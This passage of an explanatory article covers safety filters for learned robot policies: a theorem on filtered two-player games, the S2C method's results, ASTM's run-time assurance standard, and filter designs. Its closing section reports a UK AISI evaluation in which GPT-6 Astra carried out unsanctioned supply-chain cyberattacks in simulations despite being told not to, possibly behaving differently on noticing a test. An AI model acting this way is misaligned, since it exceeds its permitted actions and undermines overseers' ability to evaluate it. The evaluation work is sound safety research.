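$$\text{expl}(\pi) = V^* - \inf_{\pi'} J(\pi,\pi').$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of the game, the expected payoff when both sides play as well as possible. $J(\pi,\pi')$ is the payoff of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\pi'$, and the second term is the policy's payoff against the opponent that lowers it most. In rock-paper-scissors, $V^*$ is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who always chooses paper, so that player's exploitability is 1. A player who picks each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

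The theorem extends Oh and colleagues' result to Nash equilibria in two-player games. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. The theorem assumes that both players have perfect filters and that the game starts where both can still guarantee their own safety. Under these assumptions, equilibrium policies from the filtered game, run through the same filters, are also an equilibrium of the original game with both players restricted to safe policies.

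Suppose a player could gain by switching to a different safe policy in the original game. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so the player would also gain from that switch in the filtered game. This contradicts the assumption that the players' policies are an equilibrium of the filtered game, so no such switch exists.

In theory, a robot can rely on the filter for safety without becoming exploitable by a safe opponent. Against a reckless opponent, a perfect filter still keeps the robot safe, but the theorem does not rule out exploitation. As in the single-robot case, the theorem places no condition on what the policy proposes before filtering.

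The team's method, Safety to Competence (S2C), has two stages. The first trains a fallback policy and a safety estimate against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. The second trains the task policies in the filtered game, with no penalty for interventions. Training sometimes pits a policy against earlier versions of its opponents so that it doesn't adapt to just one rival.

The researchers compared S2C with four ordinary training methods, each run with and without the filter, and trained every method with five random seeds. In the symmetric game, S2C policies won 76.5 percent of their games, while the next best method won 56 percent. On the Elo scale used in chess, S2C scored 139 and the runner-up 37, a gap that predicts an average score of about 64 percent for S2C when the two meet. The strongest opponent in the test pool had a win rate against S2C 11 percentage points higher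 than its loss rate. Against the other methods, the margin was 54 to 75 points.

These margins are lower bounds on exploitability because the pool contained only policies from the nine methods. An opponent trained specifically to beat a finished S2C policy might do better.

S2C was not clearly safer than an ordinary policy with the filter added. With the filter on, S2C completed 90 percent of symmetric games without a violation, compared with 91.5 percent for policies trained with an adaptive violation penalty and then given the filter. The filter thus failed to prevent violations in about one S2C game in ten, and the paper leaves guarantees for imperfect filters as an open problem.

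The team then tested the attacker-defender version on a real robot against a person. The table gives the number of successes in ten games. A defender succeeds by lasting until time runs out.

| Training | Attacks won | Attacks without a violation | Defences won | Defences without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C, with filter | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Episode ends at a violation | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
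| Fixed violation penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Adaptive violation penalty | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The CPO robot had no violations as defender, but it wandered across the field and never stopped the attacker, so its safety was of little use. The person reached higher average peak speeds against S2C than against any other method, so an easier opponent is unlikely to explain S2C's results. But with only ten games per role, chance could easily explain its lead over the second method. S2C was also the only method with a filter on the real robot, so these games can't separate the benefit of training with the filter from the benefit of running it during the games.

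The trials show that the filter can run on a small computer. They don't resolve the complaint about noisy state estimates, because an external tracking system located both players, using base stations at two corners of the field and a tracker on each player.

The experiments didn't test any S2C policy without its filter, so nobody knows how much these policies depend on it. The results support training with a filter that will stay on, especially since adding the same filter to policies trained without it did not make them competitive. The results don't show that a policy trained to work without a filter, using a penalty or distillation, would do worse.

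### What aviation guidance requires

Aviation has a standard for software that runs behind a permanent filter. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, applies mainly to uncrewed aircraft. It covers functions, including machine learning, that have not been assured by the usual aerospace methods, and calls them complex functions. ASTM first approved the standard in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition as active.

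The architecture surrounds the complex function with four parts that engineers must develop to an assured level. An input manager checks the incoming data, and a safety monitor watches the aircraft, the complex function or both. A switch selects which commands reach the aircraft, and a recovery function takes over when the monitor's inner boundary is crossed. Crossing the monitor's outer boundary means that the RTA system has failed.

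Several of ASTM's requirements match the conditions behind a filter's guarantee:

- **Coverage.** Engineers must work out where the monitor can detect trouble and where a recovery function can deal with it. They may use the system only where the two overlap. If a drone's monitor works up to 120 metres and its recovery parachute needs at least 30 metres to open, the system covers heights from 30 to 120 metres.
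- **Data.** The input manager must check all data for consistency, for instance by comparing independent measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves. The recovery function may use only data that has passed these checks.
- **Timing.** Engineers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If detection and switching take 0.3 seconds, it needs 13.
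- **Backup.** The recovery function must have an output ready when the monitor selects it, and the system must detect and handle failures of its own parts.

ASTM also recommends, but does not require, that engineers define an acceptable false alarm rate, prevent frequent switching between the complex function and its backup, and avoid using RTA to make up for a badly designed complex function. The last recommendation arguably applies to policies that depend on a filter, because they fly safely only as long as the filter keeps correcting them.

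F3269 has no requirements on how a policy learned its task or whether the filter was on during training. It can accept an unassured policy because assured parts, such as the filter, limit what the policy can do. If those parts were removed, engineers would have to assure the policy itself, and ASTM describes complex automation as difficult to certify by traditional methods. ASTM also expects RTA to reduce the work of upgrading the complex function after certification, which supports the argument that a permanent filter makes retraining easier.

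When ASTM wrote F3269, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with such functions, so the standard's careful description of how to keep a filter is not proof that regulators will accept one.

### Designs between keeping and removing

Training a policy to need few interventions is worthwhile even if engineers never plan to remove the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that reliance on a filter is harmless if the filter stays in place, but this is true only while the filter works. Suppose the filter fails on 1 trip in 10,000. A policy that crashes on 90 percent of unfiltered trips will then crash on about 9 trips in 100,000 because of those failures, while a policy that crashes on 1 percent of unfiltered trips will crash on about 1 trip in a million.

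The automatic ground-collision system that saved the student F-16 pilot divides the work similarly. ASTM describes such systems as letting the pilot fly until ground impact is imminent, then taking over and returning control once the aircraft is heading clear of nearby terrain. A pilot who needed the system on every flight would be a poor pilot. But when a backup rarely intervenes, a fault in it can go unnoticed for years, so engineers need to test it deliberately.

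This design still requires extra computation and still overrides some actions needlessly, but it protects against failures of either the policy or the filter. It looks like the best default for a robot that can run its filter on reliable data.

A second option is to let the filter check every action but only record alarms, leaving the policy in full control. Engineers can then see what happens after each alarm and estimate the false alarm rate. They can't do this when the filter overrides an action, because they never find out whether that action would have caused an accident. This makes recording useful in simulation, or on a test track with nothing to hit.

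An alarm provides protection only if someone can act on it in time. If a robot moving at 2 metres per second raises an alarm 1 metre before an obstacle, its operator has half a second to respond. ASTM's standard allows a person to serve as the recovery function, but the standard's timing requirements would still apply. An alarm that nobody answers would not meet the requirement that the monitor activate a recovery.

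The third design keeps the filter on only in selected conditions. A warehouse robot might use its filter in aisles it shares with workers and switch it off in a fenced area. This removes needless overrides where accidents matter less, but safety now depends on detecting the condition correctly. If a worker climbs the fence, the system has to detect this and switch the filter on while the robot can still stop. A policy trained with the filter always on may also fail in the fenced area, so it needs training or testing in both modes.

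Switching the filter off wherever its sensors or model become unreliable would be a mistake, because the policy is likely to struggle in the same places. F3269 instead restricts where the aircraft may use the system. A ground robot could similarly slow down or stop when its filter becomes unreliable.

### Language-model agents

Similar questions arise for AI agents built on language models, whose developers often add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block harmful activity. In September 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI ran the tests with the model's cyber classifiers off, and the model completed an attack in 29.2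 percent of runs. AISI cautioned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI explains that in an earlier test of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI disabled the classifiers to measure the model's underlying capability. Like running a robot's policy without its filter, such tests show what a model does without one of its safeguards, but they do not show that it learned to depend on the classifiers. Such dependence could form only if the classifiers had blocked or replaced the model's actions during training, which is not mentioned in the published accounts of these tests. To test for it, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without the classifiers, each with the classifiers on and off.
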